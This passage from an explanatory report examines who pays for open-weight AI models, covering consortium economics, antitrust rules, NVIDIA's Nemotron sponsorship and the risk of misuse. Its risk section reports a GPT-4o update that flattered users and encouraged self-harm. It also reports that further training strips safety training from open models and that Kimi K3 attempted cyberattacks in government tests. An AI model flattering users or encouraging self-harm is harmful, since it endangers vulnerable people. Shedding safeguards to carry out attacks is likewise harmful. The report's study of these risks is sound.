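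OpenAI's signature is surprising because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two laboratories as allies on the opposing side two days before the letter appeared. Closed laboratories stand to benefit if governments scrutinise open models more closely. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release models.

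Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He considers them a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. He agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, but he did not agree that open weights make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He asked the government to keep powerful chips from authoritarian countries, stop large-scale distillation of closed models and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

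AI Central observes that these proposals match Anthropic's commercial interests. Many signatories' positions also match their own. Palantir, for example, had already announced that it would build custom open-weight models with Nvidia for US government agencies. Either side could still be right, but their commercial interests make their statements weak evidence about who benefits.

The letter also contains no plan to build a joint model and commits nobody to pay for one. Split equally among 270 signatories, a $2 billion model would cost each about $7.4 million, which many of them could afford. But free riders want open models just as much as paying members do, so a signature does not show whether a company would pay.

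The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which companies have supported for decades even though their competitors use it too. The comparison works better for using models than for funding them. A company that fixes a fault in shared software usually pays a few programmers and benefits at once, whether or not others contribute, but a training run needs a very large sum before anyone benefits.

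### How building together could weaken competition

If ten competitors overcome the free-rider problem and train one model together, their customers get one model where they might have had ten. Taylor and Tan count avoiding duplicated base training as a saving. A competition authority would also regard the duplicated work as independent research, because one of the ten teams might have found something that the joint team missed.

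Members may also compete less afterwards, because a firm that has paid for the shared model has less reason to outdo it. Firms that work together on a model learn about each other's costs, plans and release dates, which makes it easier for them to avoid competing.

No company consortium has yet built a frontier model, so there is no direct evidence of these effects. Most of the current debate concerns cooperation on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share testing methods and take part in joint evaluations. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

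The newsletter also discusses Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding security flaws in critical infrastructure. Its members get exclusive access to Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model. An analysis in the economics publication ProMarket argued that the arrangement could break US competition law, though this is a legal opinion, not a court ruling.

Project Glasswing points to a difficulty for any consortium that relies on member benefits. A more valuable exclusive benefit is better at attracting paying members, but it also looks more like a way for leading companies to shut out rivals. A few months of early access to a model that everyone later receives restricts rivals much less than permanent exclusivity, but it still gives members a lead.

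The seriousness of the worry depends mostly on who joins. Lambert has in mind companies that use open models, few of which would train a frontier model alone. A model they built together would give customers another choice besides the closed laboratories. If the leading laboratories built it together, one model might replace several. Publishing the weights helps in both cases, because members cannot keep the model from competitors.

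Members could also compete on what they add to the model. One reader of Lambert's essay predicted that they would compete to run it more efficiently, add better safeguards and adapt it to particular industries.

### How competition law treats joint research

American law generally allows competitors to do research together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, some agreements are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without examining their effects. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. Courts judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms.

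Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts may not treat a joint research venture as illegal per se under antitrust law and must consider its effects on the relevant markets. Companies can also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of their venture. Anyone who then sues over conduct covered by the notice and wins can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs, instead of the usual triple damages.

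The Act does not cover everything that members might agree on:

| What members agree to do | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Pay for and train one model together | The court weighs benefits against harms |
| Charge the same price for hosting it | Illegal per se if they are competing hosts |
| Divide customers or countries among themselves | Illegal per se if they are competitors |
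| Stop training models of their own | Hard to defend unless the joint project reasonably needs it |
| Tell each other when their own next models will appear | Risky, because it helps competitors coordinate |

Companies used to have more specific guidance. Under guidelines from 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC presumed a research venture lawful if at least three other independent groups had the means and incentive to do closely comparable research, as the think tank ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explain. A separate rule protected most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market.

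A consortium of companies that only use models would probably have met the research test, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all have remained outside it. A consortium that included two of those three might not have. The result also depends on how a court defines the market. If the court counted only developers of open-weight models, there would be fewer independent rivals, and several of them would be Chinese.

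The two agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. They had published no replacement by July, according to AI Central. The responses to the inquiry conflict:

- ITIF and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) want the 20% rule back, and ICLE also proposes a 25% limit for research ventures.
- The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wants protection for joint research in new technologies where it is appropriate.
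- The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stricter enforcement, wants no such safe harbours at all.
- Attorneys general from 11 states and the District of Columbia oppose exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

The legal uncertainty itself discourages cooperation. Just Security reports that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other laboratories, even about security, and small firms have less money for legal advice. But a consortium doesn't have to wait for new guidelines. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has resumed giving opinions on planned collaborations. Members could therefore ask for one before they spend any money.

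Officials have been less sympathetic to a special exemption for AI. In September 2026 Amodei called on laboratories to slow down together, which could require relief from antitrust law. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety.

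These remarks concerned safety and do not settle how officials would treat a joint model. A consortium has a better legal position than an agreement to slow down, because it would add a product to the market. Its main difficulty would be the information its members have to share. Competitors can share technical details of a security flaw fairly safely, but discussing training budgets, model capabilities or release dates is much riskier legally, and a joint training run cannot avoid these subjects. Members could reduce the risk by giving the work to a separate organisation with its own staff and by never discussing their own models there.

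The European Union has more definite rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, but a European Commission regulation in force since July 2023 exempts many joint research projects. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25%. If their share later exceeds that limit, the exemption generally continues for two more years, and ICLE wants American agencies to adopt the same grace period.

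The regulation also requires that all partners have access to the final results. A consortium that publishes its weights could easily meet this condition, though partners may need the code and data as well. Partners may not fix prices or forbid each other to do independent research in the same field after the project ends. A project above the 25% limit is not automatically illegal, but its members must show that it meets the general rules. Companies with no models of their own would probably stay well below the limit, but a group of leading laboratories could exceed it.

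### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

In a Manhattan Institute plan, Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose a way to get open models without a consortium. American laboratories are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal guarantee that they can cooperate against security threats, including attempts by Chinese companies to copy their models through distillation. Under the plan, a laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of their risks.

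The schedule matters because businesses find it hard to build on American open models when they cannot tell whether there will be another. This is the same need for a secure supply that Lambert describes, but the two plans meet it in different ways:

| | Company consortium | Manhattan Institute plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for training | The members, each paying a share | Each laboratory, for its own models |
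| What the payers get | Early access and a say in the design | Legal protection when they cooperate on security |
| What everyone else gets | A joint model | Regular releases from several laboratories |
| Who designs the model | The members | Each laboratory |

The plan deals with the free-rider problem by giving laboratories a benefit they can get only by publishing. In the earlier formula, b is now legal protection instead of early access. The cost c is smaller than in a consortium because laboratories train models for their own business anyway. By publishing, they give up some sales and some of their lead over competitors.

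The plan works only if b exceeds that loss, and it may not. Woodward and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, suggest that companies can already cooperate lawfully on safety. If they are right, the laboratories would gain little that they don't already have. New guidance from the Justice Department would make the exchange even less attractive. The plan would also face opposition from Ferguson, who objects to exemptions, and from the state attorneys general, who oppose special treatment for particular industries.

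The three proponents themselves say the range of suitable models is narrow. Each release has to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, be safe enough to publish, and not threaten the laboratories' intellectual property. An old model would be safer for a laboratory to give away, but few people would use it if Chinese developers already offered something better.

The plan would also leave all the important choices with the laboratories. A company that needs a model of a particular size, or one for a language the laboratories neglect, could adapt the models they publish but would have no vote on what they train next. A consortium would give its members that vote, but they would have to pay and agree with each other.

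## The case that chip makers, cloud firms and other sponsors gain most

A consortium has to offer its members something extra because outsiders can download the model without paying. A chip maker doesn't need that incentive, because everyone who runs the model needs hardware, which it sells. It can treat publishing a free model as an ordinary business expense, and it may gain more than anyone who uses the model.

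### How a free model earns money

Two goods are complements if a lower price for one raises sales of the other. A hotel chain, for example, can gain when an airline cuts its fares, because more people travel. A model and the chips that run it are also complements. When a good model costs nothing, more companies find uses for it, and each use takes computing time.

Software companies have long reasoned this way. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) reviews research on why firms contribute to open-source projects. Often they want to cut their own development costs, or to make a related product cheap while keeping their advantage in the product they sell.

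The same reasoning helps explain who supports open weights. Laboratories that sell access to closed models have to worry about free alternatives, whereas NVIDIA benefits from every additional model that needs its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out. "It's in our interest to help the ecosystem develop," NVIDIA vice president Bryan Catanzaro told WIRED, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Confirms Building AI Models That Compete With Its Own Biggest Customers*.

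NVIDIA also wants to depend less on a few very large customers, as Lambert observed. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products and everyone else bought $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The growth rates in that article imply that the smaller customers' share of these sales rose from about 31% to 44% in a year. Open models may have contributed, but many smaller cloud companies rent their chips to closed laboratories, so the figures do not show how much open models contributed.

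### What a $2 billion model has to earn

Gross margin is the share of revenue that a company keeps after paying to make what it sells. NVIDIA reported 74.8% for the October quarter. At a slightly more cautious 70%, a $2 billion model pays for itself when

extra sales = cost ÷ margin = $2 billion ÷ 0.7 ≈ $2.9 billion

That is about 3% of NVIDIA's revenue for the quarter to July 2026, which Fortune reported as $96.2 billion, and 2.5% of its revenue in the next quarter. If the model stays useful for eighteen months, as in the earlier consortium example, NVIDIA can spread the extra sales over six quarters and needs to sell only about 0.4% more than it otherwise would.

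NVIDIA can do this alone because it would receive most of the extra demand. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes 80–90% of revenue from AI chips, against about 7% for AMD and 1.5% for Intel. Suppose each company keeps its share of any new spending and earns the same 70% margin:

| Chip maker that pays for the model | Share of new chip spending | Rise in total chip spending needed to recover $2 billion |
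|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 85% | $3.4 billion |
| AMD | 7% | $41 billion |
| Intel | 1.5% | $190 billion |

AMD does better to let NVIDIA pay for the model and then make sure it runs on AMD's chips. NVIDIA is now large enough to pay despite this free-rider problem.

A cloud company has a weaker case for paying, because competition from other hosts of the same model keeps its margins low. At a hypothetical margin of 30%, it would need $6.7 billion of extra sales to recover $2 billion. It can also gain without paying, by hosting a model that NVIDIA or a government has funded and selling storage and security alongside it. Amazon and Google, which design their own chips, could also use free models to sell time on those chips.

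Only sales that would not have happened otherwise count towards these totals. If companies would have run a Chinese open model on the same NVIDIA chips, NVIDIA gains no sales by publishing its own. Free models can also reduce demand for chips if they need less computing. When DeepSeek released an efficient open model in January 2025, technology shares fell because investors doubted that laboratories would need as much hardware, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*.

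NVIDIA evidently expects the benefits of supporting open models to outweigh the drawbacks. The Decoder reports that a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission showed plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. NVIDIA would recover that $5.2 billion a year with $7.4 billion of extra annual sales, or about 1.6% of its revenue at the October rate. Another drawback is that open models compete with some of its largest customers. NVIDIA has put $30 billion into OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Just Launched*, so it owns part of a laboratory that free models could hurt.

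### The Nemotron Coalition

The largest sponsored project so far is the Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA launched on 16 March 2026 and named after its own family of open models. It began with eight members:

| Member | Business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | French model developer | Builds the base model with NVIDIA |
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Skills in models that handle more than text |
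| Cursor | Software for programmers | Performance requirements and test data from real work |
| LangChain | Tools for building AI agents | Expertise in tool use and long tasks, and testing |
| Perplexity | AI search service | Experience of developing and serving models |
| Reflection AI | American developer of open models | Experience of building dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Indian model developer | Work on speech and on neglected languages |
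| Thinking Machines Lab | Laboratory founded by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI | Collaboration on data |

NVIDIA and Mistral train the base model together on DGX Cloud, NVIDIA's cloud service, while the other members contribute mainly to post-training. According to IT Digest's *Mistral AI and NVIDIA Partner to Accelerate Open Frontier Models*, Mistral brings its model designs and software platform, and NVIDIA brings computing power, development tools and synthetic training data.

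The public should get a model that anyone can adapt to an industry or region, and the Nemotron 4 family will be based on it. NVIDIA promised the members a part in shaping the model while they continue to develop their own products. In the launch announcement, NVIDIA did not mention votes, early access or a share of income, and it did not name a licence. The legal text at the end, common in company announcements, left the release and timing of products to NVIDIA's "sole discretion".

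The members get few exclusive benefits, but they also pay little, because data, tests and staff time cost far less than a training run. Several members also sell products that complement the models. LangChain's tools, for example, are more useful when there are good models to use them with, and Perplexity already sends some of its users' requests to open models and others to closed ones.

Some members also depend on NVIDIA for money. NVIDIA has invested in Reflection AI, according to The Standard's *Trump intervened in Nvidia reinstatement*, and Asianet Newsable lists Thinking Machines Lab among the companies NVIDIA has backed. These ties make it harder to treat the coalition as a group of equals, though members can still disagree with NVIDIA about the design.

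### What the coalition has released

By December 2026 NVIDIA had not released a Nemotron 4 model. It had released several other open models during the year, which are easy to confuse with the joint one:

- **Nemotron 3 Super**, with about 120 billion parameters, appeared days before the coalition's launch.
- **Nemotron 3 Ultra**, with 550 billion parameters, followed in June, after NVIDIA presented it at a conference in Taipei.
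- **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning**, with 30 billion parameters, came out on 11 August. It uses only 3 billion of them for each task and runs on a single chip, as Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia launches lightweight OpenAI model for autonomous agents*, reported.

NVIDIA (2025) announced the Nemotron 3 family, including Super and Ultra, three months before the coalition existed. These models show that NVIDIA can publish open models regularly, but they provide little evidence of what the coalition adds.

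According to CNA's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*, NVIDIA employees expected in August that the largest Nemotron 4 model would have at least 1 trillion parameters and thought it could be ready by late autumn. Final training was not complete at the time. NVIDIA now plans to release a middle-sized version, Nemotron 4 Super, in early 2027, and the largest version later. It claims Super will produce text up to five times faster with accuracy close to the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* notes that nobody can check such claims before the release.

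The partners have changed too. Tom's Hardware names Baseten, H Company, Mistral, NAVER, Nous Research and Perplexity as partners for Nemotron 4 Super, though the list may be incomplete. Only Mistral and Perplexity were among the first eight. NVIDIA's own staff probably do most of the work, since its latest major model paper credits more than 570 authors.

### The argument that power moves to another layer

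Critics of sponsored openness accept that free weights are useful. They object that a company can give away a model but keep control of another layer of the AI system that every user of the model still needs, such as the chips, the software that controls the chips, the programs that run models, or the websites where people find models.

The argument originated in *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker. They developed it in a 2024 *Nature* article, *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*. They argue that even the most open model does not let people take a meaningful part in AI as long as a few firms control the computing power needed to train and run models. Those firms rent out that computing power, so they can profit when others use open models.

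In August 2026, Lee and colleagues examined whether people can avoid this problem by running models at home or in the office, on machines they own. They studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on people's own computers. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 so that Meta's LLaMA models could run on ordinary processors instead of expensive graphics chips. Widder co-wrote the study, so it extends the original argument more than it independently tests it.

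The researchers collected all 7,681 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that the project had accepted by March 2026. They sorted the changes by the part of the program affected, and linked contributors to employers through project membership, email addresses and online profiles. They also read company statements, blogs and project discussions to understand why firms took part.

Their main findings concern who does the work:

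- Individual contributors made about 65% of accepted changes in the earliest quarters but only about 30% by 2026. Company staff and the core team made most of the rest.
- The code for NVIDIA's chips attracted about 800 changes, against about 420 for Apple's. But NVIDIA's own engineers made only a minority of them, and volunteers, the core team and other companies did much of the work.
- NVIDIA went from almost no part in Vulkan, a shared standard for programming graphics chips of any make, to about half of all Vulkan changes by 2026. One of its engineers added a feature that works only on NVIDIA hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all makers could follow.
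- The companies that publish models rarely help to make them run. Across 69 model families, the typical owner made no changes at all to the code for its own models.

If a consortium publishes weights and then disbands, outside developers have to make the model usable on ordinary machines. They may do this quickly and well for a popular model, but they might take much longer to do it for a model built for a small language.

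Lee and colleagues also report that in February 2026 Gerganov and the program's core team joined Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish and download open models. The code stayed free, but one company now hosted the models, converted them into the right format and employed the maintainers of the program that ran them. They also note that Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA to avoid having a single dominant investor.

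The Standard reports that NVIDIA agreed in August to buy Hugging Face outright. The study's data end in March, so they don't cover the effects of the sale. But the data make the sale more significant, because the leading seller of AI chips would also own the main source of open models and employ the maintainers of a popular way to avoid using its chips.

Lee and colleagues counted accepted changes, which measure programming work, not sales or use. A shared standard may also improve for everyone when a skilled company contributes to it. They did not measure whether NVIDIA's work made models run more slowly on rivals' chips. They show that NVIDIA gained influence over the shared software, but not that it has used this influence to harm users.

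### Whether a sponsor's profit costs users anything

Defenders of sponsored models reply that a company can profit from a gift without making the recipient worse off. Suppose a firm pays a closed laboratory $1 million a year, of which the laboratory spends $400,000 on NVIDIA hardware. The firm then switches to an open model and spends $600,000 a year on its own NVIDIA hardware, because it uses the hardware less efficiently than the laboratory did. The firm saves $400,000 a year before any other costs of running the model. At a gross margin of 70%, NVIDIA's gross profit rises from $280,000 to $420,000.

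| Party | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's yearly cost | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | saves $400,000 |
| Laboratory's income after hardware | $600,000 | nothing | loses $600,000 |
| NVIDIA's gross profit | $280,000 | $420,000 | gains $140,000 |

The firm gains almost three times as much as NVIDIA. If 10,000 firms do the same, together they save $4 billion a year and NVIDIA gains $1.4 billion. Over eighteen months NVIDIA would earn $2.1 billion, just enough to pay for a $2 billion model. NVIDIA would gain far more than any single firm, since no firm gains more than $600,000, but the firms together would gain much more than NVIDIA.

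The result depends on whose chips the laboratory used. If it ran its model on chips of its own design, NVIDIA would gain the full $420,000, slightly more than the firm would. NVIDIA therefore has the most to gain from open models when they take work away from companies that have stopped buying its chips.

The defenders are right about users in this example, but the example assumes that hardware prices stay the same. When chips are scarce, thousands of new buyers push up the price, so companies that already rent chips pay more even if they never use the free model. Users can also lose later if they come to depend on one maker's hardware and its price then rises. That risk depends on how easily they can switch to another maker.

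### How far the software ties users to NVIDIA

A model can run on more than one make of chip. The llama.cpp project supported 17 types of hardware by March 2026. Its version for NVIDIA chips made up 24.3% of downloads, far below NVIDIA's share of the data-centre market, while the versions for Apple, Huawei, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm chips together made up 25.5%. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, but NVIDIA clearly has competition on personal machines.

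The tie to NVIDIA comes mostly from CUDA, the company's software for programming its chips. Because so many programs depend on CUDA, rivals have found it easier to imitate than to replace. AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads, for instance, built programming tools that closely follow CUDA's commands. They added small pieces of code to llama.cpp that replace each CUDA command with their own, so code written for NVIDIA's chips also runs on theirs. This makes it easier to leave NVIDIA, but the rivals have to keep following a standard that NVIDIA controls.

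Speed is a subtler tie. NVIDIA (2026) advertised Nemotron 3 Ultra as having five times the throughput, meaning the amount of text it can process in a given time, when it uses a number format called NVFP4 on the company's Blackwell chips. Other chips may run the same model without matching that speed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an NVIDIA chip costs $4 an hour to rent and produces 10 million tokens in that time, while a rival's chip costs $2 and produces 4 million. The cost per million tokens is then

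NVIDIA: $4 ÷ 10 = $0.40

Rival: $2 ÷ 4 = $0.50

The rival charges half as much per hour, but the same work costs 25% more there because it takes 2.5 times as many hours. Customers paying the higher hourly rate are free to switch but have no reason to. The same could happen with a joint model that NVIDIA trains on its own cloud and tunes for its own chips.

The largest models are the hardest to move to other hardware. A 30-billion-parameter model such as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning needs about 15 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which many makes of computer have. A 1-trillion-parameter model needs 500 gigabytes and normally a data-centre server, and NVIDIA takes most of the revenue in that market. Developers can switch away from NVIDIA, but it is difficult. The Decoder cites reports that DeepSeek trained a new model entirely on Huawei's chips, and earlier reports that a similar attempt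 had failed because the software was immature.

Lee and colleagues would require large open releases to include tested software for at least one platform other than CUDA. That would help users but weaken the sponsor's reason to pay. When a model runs better on NVIDIA's chips, NVIDIA gets a benefit that free riders do not, as a consortium member would from early access. If a joint model ran equally well on every chip, AMD's customers would gain as much as NVIDIA's, and NVIDIA would recover less of its $2 billion. NVIDIA might still pay because of its dominant market share, but a smaller sponsor probably would not.

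### What happens if the sponsor stops paying

A company that built a product on Nemotron 3 can keep using its copy whatever NVIDIA decides, but it has no guarantee that the next version will be open. Meta led the open-weight field with Llama until its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signalled that future models might not be fully open, as The Decoder reported in March.

NVIDIA has a better reason than Meta to keep publishing open models, because improved free models increase its chip sales. Lambert argues that companies give up more by publishing their best models as those models improve, but this applies mainly to companies that sell access to models. NVIDIA could still stop if large customers objected to the competition, or if Chinese developers kept publishing models that increased demand for its chips without its help.

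The coalition had an early test in November 2026, when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Huang is the company's most prominent supporter of open models, and his absence made other supporters doubt that NVIDIA would keep backing them. After his return, Kari Briski, the vice president responsible for NVIDIA's generative AI software, called open models "a long-term commitment", according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*. Mint also reports that NVIDIA has committed over $100 billion to its own computing capacity for the next five years and expects to use a growing share of it to train open models.

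These commitments pay for computing capacity that NVIDIA could use for something else. The budget for Nemotron is smaller and covers less time. Asianet Newsable, citing The Information, reports a $7 billion cap on Nemotron's cloud computing through fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. A business that plans to use Nemotron for ten years therefore has to trust that NVIDIA will still find publishing it profitable.

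If NVIDIA did stop, others would be better placed to continue the work than if they had only the weights. NVIDIA publishes the training data and methods for its Nemotron models, so a skilled group could build a successor, and Mistral will have experience from training the joint base model. But they would need another $2 billion and access to enough chips, without a sponsor that earns the money back in hardware sales.

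## The case that outsiders bear the risk of misuse

Users, members and sponsors can each decide whether an open model's benefits to them outweigh its drawbacks, but people harmed by its misuse have no such choice and may never have heard of the group that published it. Critics of open release argue that builders will publish too readily because most of the harm falls on others, an effect economists call an externality.

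Suppose the ten firms from the earlier example build their $2 billion model, which is worth $3 billion to them in total. Suppose also that publishing it adds a 1 in 500 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is

$1 trillion ÷ 500 = $2 billion

If the ten firms would suffer 1% of the expected $2 billion in damage, they have reason to count only $20 million of it. They publish because they expect to gain almost $1 billion, although the expected harm to everyone else is about twice as large. A full account would also include the benefits to other people who download the model, which could exceed $2 billion, but the firms have little reason to estimate either the harm or the benefits to others.

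### What a developer gives up

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch for abuse, block accounts, repair faults and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

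Websites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies of a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues expect this to deter many casual users, but determined people can find copies elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it.

Safeguards are also easier to remove. Some are separate programs that check requests and answers, and anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests. Further training can undo this, even by accident when someone adapts the model using harmless data. Most users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards deliberately, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that one skilled team can do it and publish the altered model for everyone else.

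Some of the harm has already happened. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and they count thousands of open-weight text models altered specifically to disable safeguards. Because the victims can live anywhere, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

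Keeping weights private does not prevent misuse either. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past AI safeguards at a high rate. They also find that closed weights could be stolen, though they knew of no publicly confirmed theft by December 2025. The largest open models are also hard to run, and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, and the developer Z.AI expect in their joint *Framework* that misuse of frontier open-weight models will come mainly from well-resourced groups. However, an organised group could afford the hardware. Eight chips at the earlier rate of $1.50 an hour each cost $12 an hour, and even several times that price would not stop a criminal business.

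### Which safeguards survive publication

Casper and colleagues looked for safeguards that a user cannot simply switch off and sorted them into five types. They also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025 to see which types the developers mentioned.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | How well it holds | Developers who mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
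| Filtering the training data | Removes dangerous material before training | The best results so far, but uneven across subjects | 6 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model to resist later changes | Outside testers have undone it with modest further training | 0 of 10 |
| Tampering tests | Removes its own safeguards to see what the model can then do | Measures the risk without reducing it | 1 of 10 |
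| Staged deployment | Widens access gradually | Works only until the weights are public | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies | Marks the weights so that investigators can identify later versions | Common modifications can erase the mark | 0 of 10 |

The last column shows how little developers disclose, but they may use safeguards they don't report. OpenAI was the only company to report tampering tests, which it did for gpt-oss.

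Filtering the training data works better than the other methods because further training cannot easily add knowledge that the model never had. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering was ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added afterwards. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

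Filtering has limits too. A model that never learned a dangerous subject can still use information about it that a user supplies. Subjects with both good and bad uses are also hard to filter. A model needs much of the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it, so removing that knowledge would make the model much less useful to programmers.

Data filtering comes before base training, so a consortium has to agree on it before spending most of its money. A partner that joins for post-training and wants stronger protection will have to rely on methods that are much easier to undo.

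### Marginal risk

None of this shows that a particular release makes the world more dangerous, since criminals may already have something just as useful. How much the release itself adds, its marginal risk, depends on what the model can do and what people can already get:

- If the model has no dangerous abilities, publishing it adds very little risk.
- If it has dangerous abilities but an equally capable open model already exists, it may still add little risk.
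- If it is far ahead of every other open model in a dangerous subject, publishing it gives people an ability that they previously had to steal, develop themselves or obtain from a closed provider.

OpenAI's gpt-oss fell into the second group. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had already reached similar scores. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what was available.

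This reasoning has a weakness when developers apply it repeatedly. Suppose each new open model raises the total risk by 5% compared with the models before it. Every developer can truthfully call that a small increase. After ten releases the risk is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times its original level, an increase of 63% that no single developer caused. A group could avoid the problem by also comparing its model with a fixed starting point, such as the best open model of two years earlier.

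Bengio and colleagues find that when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of publishing its weights may outweigh the marginal risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will accept. They say developers should not publish more capable models without evaluating the risks, including the risk that someone will remove the safeguards. They also acknowledge that marginal risk is hard to estimate, because it depends on what people do with a model after its release. They do not recommend a particular policy on open weights.

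### How far open models trail in cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long attackers might have to wait for an open model to match a closed one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025.

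The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from some a technically trained beginner could do to others that normally need ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

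The second kind of test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. To complete the attack, a model had to carry out 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. It also says its methods probably underestimate open models slightly, since it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

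The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared too late for that comparison. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institute and its US counterpart tested it shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights:

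| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US closed models | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if given initial access and told to do so. The simulated network had no human defenders or security software, so success there does not show the model could break into a well-protected company.

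Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those advances. Defenders may therefore have more than the estimated four months to prepare for attackers using open models that capable.

A joint model that performed like Kimi K3 would probably add little to what attackers already have. The most ambitious projects aim to match the leading closed models, which would remove most of the time left to prepare.

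### What novices achieved in a biology laboratory

The most serious fear is that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether large language models (LLMs), the type of model behind ChatGPT, help beginners with related laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

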